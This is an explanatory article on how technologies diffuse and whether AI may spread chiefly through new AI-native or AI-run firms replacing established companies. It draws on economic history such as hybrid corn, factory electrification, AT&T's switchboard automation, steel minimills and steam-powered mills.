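# Replacement of established companies by AI systems and the speed of technological diffusion

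## How technologies usually spread, and why AI might differ

Technological diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy, from first use to general use. It has usually taken decades. Railways, telephones and electric power all existed for a generation or more before most of the places that could use them did. Much of the delay arose inside existing organisations, which had to learn about the technology, pay for it and rearrange their work around it. Some people who expect artificial intelligence to spread faster argue that those organisations need not adopt it first. New companies built on AI, or largely run by it, could take over the markets of established ones, and the technology would then spread as fast as the new companies grew.

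### Invention, first adoption and intensive use

Many years can separate a technology's invention, its first adoption in a given firm or country, and its intensive use there. Economists call the time between invention and use in a particular place the adoption lag. The classic case is hybrid corn, a cross-bred seed that yields 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn. American breeders had the method by 1918, but good hybrids were not sold in quantity until the early 1930s in the Corn Belt and the mid-1940s in the South. Griliches (1960) found in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that even then, almost no farmer planted a whole crop with the new seed at first. Farmers tried it on a small part of their land and then expanded.

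Companies behave in much the same way. The economist Edwin Mansfield studied twelve industrial innovations and found that it took five to ten years, on average, for half the firms in an industry to start using an important one. Each firm could take as long again to use it fully. In a sample of 30 American railroads that switched to diesel locomotives, more than 70% took over eight years to complete the change, and 10% took more than 14. Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, reports these figures and adds that the overall rate of diffusion depends on the product of the rate of adoption between firms and the rate within them.

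If 80% of firms use a technology, each for a quarter of the work it could do, the technology does only 20% of that work overall. A new company founded on the technology uses it for all of that work from the first day, so only the company's market share has to grow for the technology to spread.

### The S-shaped curve

The share of people using a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. It rises slowly at first, climbs fastest around the half-way point and levels off when few non-users remain. In *Innovation and Diffusion*, a survey of the research, Hall (2004) gives two explanations. In the first, users differ in how much they stand to gain. The few with most to gain adopt early, most others follow as the price falls, and those with least to gain adopt last. In the second, users are alike but learn about the technology from each other, so adoption is slow until enough people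 have it to tell many others. Both mechanisms can operate at once. The steepness of the curve varies widely between technologies. Clothes washers took over 40 years to go from a quarter to three quarters of American households, while video recorders took less than ten.

The usual formula for the curve is the logistic:

s(t) = 1/(1 + ((1 − s0)/s0)e^(−rt))

Here s(t) is the new technology's share at time t, as a fraction between 0 and 1; s0 is its share at t = 0; e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718; and r is the speed of diffusion per year. In Griliches's corn data, hybrid seed went from 12% to 88% of the acreage in four years at a speed of 1.0, and in eight years at a speed of 0.5.

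The logistic formula is the same whether the new technology's output comes from old companies that have changed their methods or from new companies that have taken their customers. Suppose output made with the new technology grows at one rate and output made with the old technology at another. The ratio of new to old then grows at the difference between the two rates, and converting that ratio into a share gives exactly the logistic formula, with r equal to the difference. Metcalfe derives the curve this way, from competition between rivals.

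Suppose AI-based companies start with 1% of sales in a market of constant size, and r is 0.5. They hold about 4% after three years, half the market after a little over nine, and 90% after between thirteen and fourteen. At the start, their sales grow at nearly 50% a year while their rivals' sales barely change. By the time they hold half the market, their rivals' sales are shrinking at a rate of 25% a year. A 4% share after three years is therefore weak evidence for either a high or a low share in year ten, because a technology that will stall at 5% looks much the same at that stage.

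Real cases depart from the logistic curve, which is exact only for two rivals with a constant gap between their growth rates. That gap can change because old technologies often improve under pressure, as sailing ships did in the age of steam. Adoption may also level off well below 100%. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, hybrid corn settled at roughly 30 to 60% of the acreage because it was not profitable on poorer land. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies stop following a logistic path once the data include how intensively adopters use them. The formula is therefore useful for estimating orders of magnitude but poor for forecasting a particular industry.

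### How long adoption has taken

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

Records seldom show when a country first used a technology, so the two economists inferred the date from later figures. Growth in use is steep soon after adoption and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still bending sharply must have started recently. The working version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), dates the adoption of powered merchant ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788. The method gave plausible and precise estimates for only about two thirds of the country-technology pairs.

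Lags have shortened over time. In the same version, a technology that came ten years later reached countries 4.3 years faster on average. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The trend was almost equally steep before and after 1950, so it began before digital technology.

Economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, extended the exercise in 2026 to 31 technologies in 139 countries. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, put the average lag at 41 years, with a very wide spread:

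| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Solar power and electric vehicles are exceptions to this pattern, so recent inventions do not always spread quickly. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) attributes much of the difference to infrastructure, because technologies that run on existing networks spread quickly, while those that need new infrastructure, such as charging stations for electric cars, are held back until it is built. The figures also somewhat understate the lag for the newest technologies. The records end in 2023, so a technology from 2009 cannot show a lag of more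 than 14 years, and the average leaves out countries that have not yet adopted it.

The telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world, whereas OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). But these figures only measure how soon countries start using a technology. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that over two centuries poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies but fell further behind in how widely they used them. Similarly, companies could put a chatbot on every office computer and still work much as they did before. If AI spreads slowly, it will be because firms take a long time to use it intensively.

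### Conversion and replacement

An established firm, which economists call an "incumbent", is a company that already operates with older methods when a new technology arrives. An entrant is a new firm, or an existing firm new to a market, that competes with established ones. The technology can come into general use in either of two ways.

A technology spreads by conversion when established firms adopt it and reorganise around it. For example, a factory owner might scrap the steam engine and lay out the plant again for electric motors. A technology spreads by replacement when new firms that use it take over established firms' markets, and the established firms shrink or close. The two often mix, since an established firm may convert because a new firm has begun to take its customers.

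The replacement of established companies is part of what economists call creative destruction, in which new products and methods drive out old ones and often the businesses that depended on them. Fortune (2025) gives the examples of steam locomotives displacing horse-drawn wagons and online shops emptying shopping malls. The idea is central to the economics of growth, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) awarded half of that year's economics prize to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for their theory of sustained growth through creative destruction.

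With AI, the entrant could take two forms. An AI-native firm is designed around AI from the start, but people still do part of the work. An example would be an accountancy practice in which AI prepares every return and three accountants check and sign them. In an AI-run firm, AI systems make the day-to-day decisions and do nearly all the work, under human or corporate owners. An example would be an online shop where AI chooses the stock, sets the prices, deals with suppliers and answers customers, while the owner reads the accounts. The difference affects how fast each firm can grow. To double its output, an AI-native firm may have to find and train more people, whereas an AI-run firm mostly has to buy more computing power, though it still needs customers, money and any physical goods its trade involves.

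### The claim that AI will spread by replacement

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues that companies' slowness to adopt new technology will only delay AI's effect on jobs. He is defending his prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He accepts that adoption will take years in some places, which is why his prediction extends to five years even though AI able to do most or all jobs may arrive much sooner. But he expects startups to act as "glue" that makes adoption easier for traditional companies. If that fails, he writes, "the startups may simply disrupt the incumbents directly", and large enterprises would give way to startups that employ far fewer people for the same output.

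Amodei argues that AI will spread slowly only if conversion and replacement are both slow. Replacement avoids obstacles inside established firms, such as old software, settled routines and managers who must agree, but the argument is weaker where new entrants face the same obstacles. Amodei supports the claim about conversion with the record pace at which enterprises are adopting AI, but describes only a mechanism for replacement and gives no example.

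A month later Amodei gave more detail in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic's revenue had grown from nothing to about $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. Large companies nonetheless adopted its coding tool many months later than startups, because the purchase had to pass legal, security and compliance checks and leaders had to explain it to the managers below them. Amodei expected AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". Revenue measures what customers spend, so it is only a rough guide to how far they have reorganised. If large companies really trail startups by months, most of them have time to catch up before an entrant can grow big enough to hurt them, so replacement becomes important where the gap is years.

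Put fully, the claim that replacement will make AI spread fast rests on a chain of conditions:

1. AI can do the whole of a firm's work. Doing most of the tasks is not enough if the remainder still needs a large staff. Patel suspected in the same interview that missing capability, more than slow diffusion, was what held AI back.
2. Founding such a firm is cheap and quick, so that many people try and failures cost little.
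3. Customers and regulators let it in. Buyers must trust a supplier with no history, and in some trades the law demands a licence or a responsible person.
4. It can grow fast once it is in, which takes capital, computing power, suppliers and, in many industries, buildings and equipment.
5. Established firms do not adapt first.

The five conditions are linked, so multiplying their separate probabilities would be a mistake. If they were independent and each had an 80% chance, all five would hold only about a third of the time. But AI that could do all of a firm's work would make the firm cheaper to found and perhaps easier to trust. It would also help established firms adapt, which would make replacement less likely.

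These failures would have different consequences. If AI can do only part of the work, new companies will be built around AI but will grow only as fast as they can hire. If regulators keep AI-run firms out of medicine or banking, replacement may still be fast in trades that need no licence. If established firms adapt before new ones can replace them, replacement fails but AI still spreads quickly. Diffusion will be slow only if something holds back both old and new companies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have set out the main opposing view, argue that this is the case because people, organisations and institutions change slowly however capable the technology becomes.

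## Why established firms change slowly

An established firm can be slow to adopt a better technology even when its managers understand it and have the money to buy it. Sometimes the old method is still cheaper. In other cases the new method would save money, but only after the firm has reorganised its work. A new firm avoids some of these obstacles but not others, so the case for fast replacement of established firms depends on which obstacles cause most of the delay.

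### Plants that still pay their way

The money a firm has spent building a plant is a sunk cost, because the firm cannot get it back by closing the plant. In 1960 the economist W. E. G. Salter worked out that a firm should therefore keep an old plant running as long as its operating cost per unit is below a new plant's full cost per unit, including construction.

Suppose an old factory spends $8 on wages, fuel and materials for each unit it makes. A new factory would spend only $5, but building it adds $4 per unit over its life, so its full cost is $9. The new factory has the better design, but the old factory's owner would lose $1 per unit by switching. If better machines later bring the new factory's full cost down to $7, switching saves $1 per unit and the old factory should close.

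A new firm facing the same figures needs a price of at least $9 to recover its investment, while the old factory can stay open at any price above $8. At $8.50, the old factory survives and nobody builds a new one. Sunk costs therefore slow replacement as well as conversion. New firms can still enter if demand outgrows the old plants, because the price then rises enough to pay for new plants.

Under Salter's rule, a steel mill is much better protected from new rivals than an office is. If building the mill accounted for half the cost of its steel, the mill should close only when a rival's full cost is less than half its own. An accountancy practice's costs are mostly wages, which it can stop paying by cutting staff. If running costs are 90% of its total costs, it should close once a rival built on AI is more than 10% cheaper, leaving aside redundancy pay.

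### The electrification of factories

American factories took about 45 years to move from steam to electricity. Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, found that they provided less than 5% of the power capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put the share in 1919 at just over 50%. They argue that the pace was slow before the 1920s largely because, by the cost comparison Salter described, replacing steam- and water-powered plants that still worked did not pay. Owners of water-powered mills had faced similar switching costs when steam arrived.

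Electricity also needed a different kind of factory. In a steam-powered plant, one large engine turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows beside the shafts. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were running, and a broken shaft could stop every machine in a room.

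The first factories to buy large electric motors usually replaced the steam engine with them and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some firms moved to "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. Group drive allowed new kinds of building. The Keating Wheel Company's 1897 factory in Connecticut, for example, had workshops in six separate wings, which a single engine could hardly have powered through belts. The last step was "unit drive", with a motor for each machine. Owners could then place machines in the order the work was done, run cranes where the shafts had been, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings.

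Switching to electric power saved little by itself because energy made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, according to Devine. The larger gain came from the new factory layout. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Satisfied users wrote these reports, so the typical gain was probably smaller. But a factory that kept its old shafts could get hardly any of this gain, and some older plants used electric motors to turn line shafts until the 1960s.

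Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s. Output relative to labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright attribute the surge only partly to electricity. The end of mass immigration had made labour scarce, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave firms another reason to reorganise. Power from the large utilities had also become much cheaper from about 1914. A new factory in 1900 could have had the ideal layout, but it would still have had to generate its own electricity or pay a high price for it.

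In *Computer and Dynamo*, David explicitly compared electric power with computers, which were also spreading quickly while measured productivity grew slowly. Both technologies needed what economists call complementary investment, meaning the new processes, skills, data and organisation that a technology requires before it yields a return.

### The productivity J-curve

Complementary investment can lower a firm's measured productivity before raising it. Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces $10 million of goods a year, then moves ten of them from production to redesigning its processes. Output falls to $9 million with the same payroll, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten employees are building something valuable. If the new process later allows the 100 employees to produce $13 million, measured productivity jumps, because nobody recorded the redesign as an investment.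 On a graph, the dip and later rise look roughly like a J.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve. They found evidence of it among listed American companies that invested in software and in research and development.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern among manufacturers adopting AI. It used a 2021 survey of factories, conducted with the US Census Bureau, and data tracking about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017. The technologies were mostly systems that predict or recognise things, such as cameras that detect faulty products and software that forecasts when a machine will need repair. About 23% of factories used some form of AI in 2021, usually for a small part of their work.

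Every estimate of AI's early effect on productivity was negative, but the size depended on the method. Among otherwise similar factories, those whose AI use was one standard deviation higher (a measure of the typical spread between factories) were 1.3% less productive. Comparing firms with their own earlier performance gave a loss of about 2%.

McElheran and colleagues used a third method to try to correct for the fact that factories choose whether to adopt AI. Managers who reported no shortage of AI skills were more likely to adopt it, so the researchers used this answer to isolate adoption that did not depend on how well the factory was already doing. The estimated loss was then 0.59 log points, or about 45%. This figure is a poor guide to the typical factory because it describes only the roughly 3% of the sample that adopted AI solely because they happened to have the skills, and these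 factories were also unusually likely to have poor digital records. The evidence that adoption caused a loss is much stronger than the evidence for the size of that loss.

AI adoption reduced productivity most at older factories. In those at least 25 years old, it led managers to drop practices that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor staff and making sure everyone knew the production targets. The loss of these practices accounted for about a third of the fall in productivity at old factories. In the data that followed firms over time, AI's estimated effect on productivity was positive for very young firms. Losses were smaller in firms that aimed to grow through new products and new markets, but not in firms that competed mainly on low cost.

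Firms that had adopted AI by 2017 increased their sales, employment and output per worker faster than other firms up to 2021, though the older adopters gained less. The faster growth fits the rising part of the productivity J-curve, but the comparison covers only firms that survived, and early adopters may have been better run in other ways.

The survey came before the spread of AI systems that write, program and carry out office tasks. An office has no production line to disrupt, so its early losses may be smaller. But like the old factories, it has working habits that its staff would have to give up before the new ones worked well.

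### Rules that accumulate with age

Established firms often lead in bringing new technologies into use. *Why Don't Old Firms Do New Things?* (Crouzet, He and colleagues, 2025) examines 10,876 technological inventions of the 20th century, collected from the titles of Wikipedia articles. It uses a language model to classify whether the company most successful in bringing each one into use was less than ten years old. Old companies led in a share of cases roughly comparable to their share of employment, about 80%. The count is only approximate, because the model could not classify some cases and fame may have influenced its answers. It is still hard to reconcile with the idea that new technologies generally need new firms.

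DuPont was more than 100 years old when it made a success of nylon, and established drug companies succeeded with antibiotics. But new companies led in cars, aircraft, semiconductors and most software. Crouzet and colleagues argue that old firms do well when a technology suits the way they already work. Making nylon was similar to making rayon, which DuPont already did. Software needed flexibility and experiment, but hardware makers were organised to pay attention to detail and prevent errors.

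Explanations for why established firms change slowly are easy to invent afterwards, so researchers built a model and tested it. In the model, a firm starts with one line of business. When a new kind of problem arises, managers pay to solve it once and write a rule, so the same problem costs nothing the next time. The rules are useful, and older firms have more of them.

Later the firm gets the chance to start a second business that needs a different mix of occupations. The two businesses share functions such as IT, branding and personnel, so the old one has a say in how the new one operates. Its managers object to some of the new managers' solutions, and they object more often when the two kinds of work differ more in style. Each objection goes to a committee, where the new managers must justify their solution against the existing rules. The share of their time left for productive work is:

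η = 1 − γΔ

Here Δ is the difference in working style, which sets how often the two sides disagree, and γ is the time it takes to settle disagreements, which rises with the number of rules.

In a young firm with γ = 0.25, managers keep 99.5% of their time if the new business is very similar to the existing one (Δ = 0.02) and 95% if it is less similar (Δ = 0.2). In an old firm with γ = 1, they keep 98% and 80%. Age therefore hardly matters when the two businesses are very similar, but when they differ more, the old firm builds a smaller version of the new business and grows more slowly. Employee reviews support the assumption about rules, because staff at older companies more often mention rules and complain about time wasted in meetings.

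To test the prediction, Crouzet and colleagues needed to measure how far a new technology would change the style of work in an industry. They did this in three steps:

1. They took scores from the US Department of Labor that rate each occupation on 16 characteristics, such as attention to detail, independence and innovation. Averaging these over everyone employed in an industry gives the industry's "workstyle".
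2. They compared the text of new patents with descriptions of each occupation's tasks. Employment tends to fall in occupations whose routine tasks resemble the patents and to rise in those whose non-routine tasks do, so they could predict the mix of occupations five years ahead.
3. They calculated the workstyle of the predicted mix and measured its distance from the current one.

In American data from 2003 to 2019, a one-standard-deviation larger predicted workstyle change was associated with about 0.3 log points, or roughly 35%, more venture capital investment in the industry. Venture capital goes to young companies, so this suggests that investors expected them to do well in industries with larger predicted changes.

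Neither the total number of patents nor the number in fast-moving fields had a significant link with venture investment. Crouzet and colleagues write that breakthrough patents had no significant link either, but their figures show a modest, statistically significant one. The evidence on company growth is clearer. Young firms grew faster than old ones where the predicted workstyle change was large, and none of the patent counts affected the gap. Company size and access to finance did not explain the result either.

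Changes in workstyle had only a small effect on companies' growth. A change one standard deviation larger is estimated to add about 2 percentage points to a five-year-old listed company's sales growth over five years, and to subtract about 2.6 points from a 50-year-old one's. The effect turns from positive to negative at a company age of about 13 years. At that pace, young firms would need decades to displace old ones, unless a technology changed workstyle far more than usual.

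AI might greatly change the mix of occupations in a firm, depending on how the firm uses it. If employees keep their jobs and use AI as an assistant, the mix changes little and, under the model, established firms face no great handicap. If AI takes over most of the jobs, the remaining people do very different work, such as checking results and handling exceptions. The model then predicts that old firms will struggle, although none of the data comes from a change on that scale.

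### Undercutting one's own product

An established firm also has less to gain from a new product that takes sales from its existing one. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962, and economists call it the replacement effect. (The name refers to a firm replacing its own profits.)

Suppose a company earns $10 million a year from its current product, and a better product would earn $12 million a year for any firm that sold it. The company would gain only $2 million a year by launching the better product, because sales of the old one would end. A new firm would gain the full $12 million. If the better product costs the equivalent of $5 million a year to develop, developing it would be profitable for the new firm but not for the established one.

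Today, firms that charge for time have an obvious reason to adopt AI slowly. If AI cuts a ten-hour legal task to one hour, a law firm that bills by the hour loses most of its fee, while a new firm that charges a fixed price has no hourly fees to lose.

But the argument assumes that the company can keep its $10 million by doing nothing. If it expects a rival to launch the better product and reduce its profit to $3 million, launching first is worth $9 million a year and the company should do it. The replacement effect is therefore strongest where patents, licences or loyal customers keep rivals out. A serious threat of entry weakens it, so new firms can speed up conversion without winning much of the market.

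Crouzet and colleagues doubt that fear of undercutting existing products generally holds established firms back, since these firms brought so many of the century's inventions into use. Their evidence does not rule out this effect in particular industries.

High profits can also delay change by protecting the people inside a firm who oppose it. *Internal Disagreement and Disruptive Technologies* describes two versions of this idea. Schaefer argued in 1998 that a major reorganisation encourages employees to lobby over who will gain and lose from it. This lobbying is wasteful, so firms may avoid reorganising until their survival depends on it. Dow and Perotti added in 2013 that market leaders' reserves of goodwill let internal groups resist change for longer.

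### Automating the telephone exchange

AT&T, which dominated the American telephone system, took 59 years to replace its switchboard operators with machines. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) studies the company because many of the usual explanations for delay do not apply. AT&T had plenty of capital and skilled managers, knew the technology well and made its own equipment.

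Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. A handful of independent telephone companies soon adopted it, especially for small rural exchanges where it was hard to provide service day and night. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found it no better or cheaper than its operators. The company opened its first dial service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service covered 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the last exchange, on an island off California, changed over in 1978.

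AT&T had a strong reason to automate telephone switching. The number of possible connections grows with roughly the square of the number of subscribers, and passes a billion at about 45,000 subscribers. In big cities, operators became slower and made more mistakes, and AT&T needed more and more of them. By the 1920s, operators made up over half of its workforce.

AT&T had difficulty replacing its telephone operators because nearly everything else in the business depended on them. Operators timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing, helped callers who had the wrong number and dealt with emergencies. To do without them, AT&T had to supply new telephones, directories and numbers, rewire its exchanges and sometimes put up new buildings. It also had to hire mechanics, change its accounts, get regulators to approve new prices and teach the public to dial. Callers had always asked for an exchange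 by name, so AT&T devised a dial with letters beside the digits, which let them dial the start of the name.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a firm in this position cannot change one piece at a time. One task, such as switching calls, forms part of every other activity in the firm. Automating a task saves some money, and using matching methods in connected tasks saves more. Let α/2 be the saving from automating one task and β the saving from matching methods. If each activity would otherwise cost 1, its running cost is:

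| What the firm automates | Running cost of each activity | Example with α = 0.2 and β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − β | 0.85 |
| Only the shared task | 1 − α/2 | 0.90 |
| Everything | 1 − α − β | 0.65 |

In the example, automating only the shared task makes the firm less efficient, even though the machine does that task more cheaply than a person. Automating everything cuts running costs by almost a quarter, but the firm must pay for new equipment in every activity at once. It will wait until the technology is good enough, or the market large enough, to justify the expense.

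When AT&T converted an exchange, the change was sudden. Most of the cities that Feigenbaum and Gross studied were small enough for everyone to switch to dialling at once, and the number of telephone operators in a city fell by nearly half after its first changeover. AT&T spent years preparing for the first of these changeovers, and could reuse the procedure at later exchanges.

Interdependence explains only part of the 59 years. Once AT&T knew how to automate an exchange, it delayed further mainly because automatic switching saved little in small towns. AT&T was also a regulated monopoly from 1913, so no new company could take its customers if it was slow, though Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation gave it good reasons to invest in equipment. The case therefore shows how long conversion can take when a company faces no threat of replacement.

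### What a new firm escapes

A new firm has no earlier product to protect and no rules left over from an older business. It can also choose its methods together from the start, so it avoids the costly stage in which one automated task clashes with the manual work around it. A new accountancy practice can organise its records, prices and checks around AI before it takes on its first client, but an established one has to reorganise them while still serving its existing clients by the old method.

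These advantages are largest when a technology changes how the whole firm works, and they fade as the new firm ages and writes its own rules. An established company can obtain some of them by buying a new firm or setting up a separate unit. In the model of Crouzet and colleagues, a separate unit helps only if it shares no IT, personnel or other functions with its parent, because the old business can interfere through shared functions.

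A new firm still has to make the complementary investment. It has no old routines to dismantle, but it begins without the data, trained staff and working knowledge that an established firm has built up. It also faces external obstacles. A new telephone company in 1900 would have had to teach its customers to dial, and its switches would have been no more suitable for a large city than AT&T's. Because established rivals' plant costs are sunk, they can keep selling at prices too low for a new firm to recover the cost of its own plant.

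The other weakness of new firms is that they depend on investors for money. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) built a model in which firms become expert in the technologies they have already developed, which leaves emerging technologies to young firms. But when finance tightens, investment in new technologies falls more than investment in mature ones. An established firm can cover the early losses of a new method with profits from its old business, whereas a new firm has to persuade investors to pay for them.

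## How new firms have spread technology before

In some industries, a better method has spread mostly through new firms, while established firms hardly changed. Economists can measure the new firms' contribution if they have records of individual plants or shops over many years. They divide the industry's productivity growth into the part from improvement within surviving businesses and the part from replacing some businesses with others.

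### Dividing up productivity growth

Suppose every firm in an industry produces 100 units per worker. Over ten years, firms with 60% of the workers raise their output per worker to 110. Firms with the other 40% close, and their workers move to new firms that produce 150 per worker. Average output per worker is now 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 150 = 126. Improvement within surviving firms contributed 0.6 × 10 = 6 of the 26-unit rise. Replacement contributed 0.4 × 50 = 20, or about three quarters of the rise.

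In real industries, some surviving firms also grow at the expense of others, so the usual calculation has three parts. Let s be a firm's share of the industry and p its productivity, with 0 marking the start of the period and 1 the end. The change in average productivity is the sum of:

- s0(p1 − p0) for each surviving firm, which measures improvement within firms
- (s1 − s0)p1 for each surviving firm, which measures movement of business between survivors
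- s1p1 for each new firm, minus s0p0 for each firm that closed, which measures entry and exit

In the example, the middle part is zero because the surviving firms keep 60% of the workers throughout.

This calculation can overstate or understate what the new firms caused. Without them, the firms that closed might have stayed open and reached 110 like the others. The average would then have been 110, so the new firms would have raised it by 16 rather than 20. But if the surviving firms improved only because new ones were taking their customers, the new firms caused the whole rise of 26.

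### Retail and steel

American retailing went through a massive restructuring in the 1990s while new technology was arriving. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006) found in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* that virtually all the industry's growth in output per worker came from productive new establishments displacing much less productive ones that closed.

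An establishment is a single shop, however, so when an old chain opens a branch in a new town and drives out the local shops, the branch counts as an entry. The finding therefore shows that better retailing spread mostly through new shops rather than changes to old ones, but not that young companies beat old ones.

In steel, economists can see which technology each plant used. An integrated steel mill turns iron ore into iron in a blast furnace and then into steel in a second furnace. A minimill melts scrap in an electric furnace and can operate economically at a much smaller size. *Reallocation and Technology* (Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2013) tracks American steel plants from 1963 to 2002. An integrated plant could not become a minimill, so the new technology could spread only as minimills opened and grew. Steel products barely changed over that period, which makes the plants easier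 to compare.

Steel plants' total factor productivity, meaning their output relative to all the labour, materials and equipment used, rose by 22% over the period. Improvement within plants that stayed open accounted for 9.5 percentage points of this. The rest came from plants opening and closing and from output moving between surviving plants. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker attribute about 44% of the growth directly to minimills. Roughly half of that share came from minimills taking business from less productive integrated plants, and the other half from improvements at the minimills.

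Minimills also raised productivity indirectly. By 2002 integrated plants had caught up with minimills in average productivity, largely because the weaker integrated plants had lost business or closed. Minimills at first made mostly steel bar, for which quality matters less than for sheet. Integrated plants that specialised in bar often closed, while those that made sheet had been more productive to begin with and were much more likely to survive. The accounting records this improvement as a change among plants using the old technology, although competition from minimills seems to have driven it.

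Other causes explain the growth less well. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker estimate that competition from imports could account for at most a third of it. Better management does not seem to explain the minimills' advantage either, because minimills were also more productive than integrated plants owned by the same company. About 9% of steel companies owned both kinds of plant, and they made 43% of the industry's output, so one plant could replace another without a new company replacing an old one, as in retail.

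Minimills made 24% of hot-rolled bar in 1977 and 81% in 2002. By the logistic formula, this is a diffusion speed of about 0.10 a year, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 in the hybrid corn examples. In sheet steel, minimills had only about 15% of the market in 1997. Electric furnaces could not make sheet until engineers improved them, starting in the mid-1980s. Under Salter's rule, many integrated plants would have stayed open in the meantime, because their owners had already paid to build them.

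The slow change still had a large effect on workers. Employment in the industry fell from about 500,000 in 1960 to 100,000 in 2000, while production fell only from 130 million to 110 million tons.

### Learning to run a cotton mill

New firms do not always know how best to organise work around a new technology. This was a serious problem in French cotton spinning in the early 19th century. Spinners had worked at home with a wheel that made one thread at a time. The new machines spun many threads at once but usually needed water power and closer supervision, so owners had to put them in factories.

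*Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) uses surveys of French plants from around 1800 and the 1840s to compare cotton spinning with metallurgy and papermaking. Metallurgy and papermaking also received new machinery in this period, but they had already operated in plants for centuries and could fit the machines into their existing way of working.

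Most early cotton mill owners had no experience of manufacturing. In a sample of 148 spinning businesses, 62.5% of the owners had been traders, bankers or commercial employees, and only 10% came from another industry. Some of their mills were far more productive than others. Between 1806 and 1840, productivity rose by an estimated 82%, even though the mills had already mechanised by 1806. Nearly all of this growth came from unproductive mills closing and better ones opening. Productivity rose by 68% in metallurgy and 33% in papermaking, but in those industries plants at every level of productivity improved.

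The owners had to work out how to design a cotton mill. Rooms needed to be wide enough for one worker to operate two machines placed back to back, and the walls had to withstand constant vibration. Workers needed daylight, and gas lamps could set fire to the cotton dust. Owners also had to find a new way to pay workers. Merchants had paid home spinners by the piece, but in a factory the whole production line set the pace.

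Early mills varied almost at random in their number of floors and floor plan, which suggests that the owners were experimenting. Later designs were much more alike. Juhász and colleagues also found that in the early period, mills that opened later were more productive, even after allowing for their newer machines. If the main difficulty had been learning to operate the machines, the older mills should have had an advantage, but many seem to have been held back by unsuitable buildings.

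In French spinning, factories replaced home spinners, and then better-organised factories replaced many of the first ones. The second stage took more than 30 years and brought much of the productivity gain. A new technology can take over an industry well before firms know how to use it efficiently.

### Steam power in American mills

Steam power spread slowly through American flour and lumber mills, even though most mills closed within ten years and new ones replaced them. In *Gaining Steam*, Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025) examined why the arrival of so many new mills did not make steam spread faster.

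Mills are a good place to study this question because switching to steam required little reorganisation. A steam engine turned the same machinery as a water wheel, whereas factories later had to change their whole layout to benefit fully from electric motors. Steam and water mills also bought the same materials, made the same products and sold them to the same local customers. A mill that kept its water wheel therefore probably didn't do so to protect its working habits or customer relationships.

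Hornbeck and colleagues transcribed all the known surviving mill records from the American manufacturing censuses of 1850, 1860, 1870 and 1880. They studied about 80,000 records, each describing one mill in one year, and matched mills between censuses by hand, using details such as name, trade and location. The table gives the share of all mills in each group. "New" means the mill had opened since the previous census. Columns may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

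| Type of mill | 1860 | 1870 | 1880 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, using steam | 23% | 28% | 37% |
| New, using water | 56% | 58% | 41% |
| Established, already using steam | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Established, switched from water to steam | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Established, still using water | 18% | 11% | 14% |

Steam power spread among mills almost entirely through new mills replacing old ones. New mills were about four times as likely to use steam as established mills that had used water at the previous census. In 1860, 29% of new mills used steam, compared with about 8% of those established mills. By 1880 the figures had risen to about 47% and 12%. Of the steam mills operating in 1880, 84% had opened in the previous ten years and only 5% had switched from water in that time.

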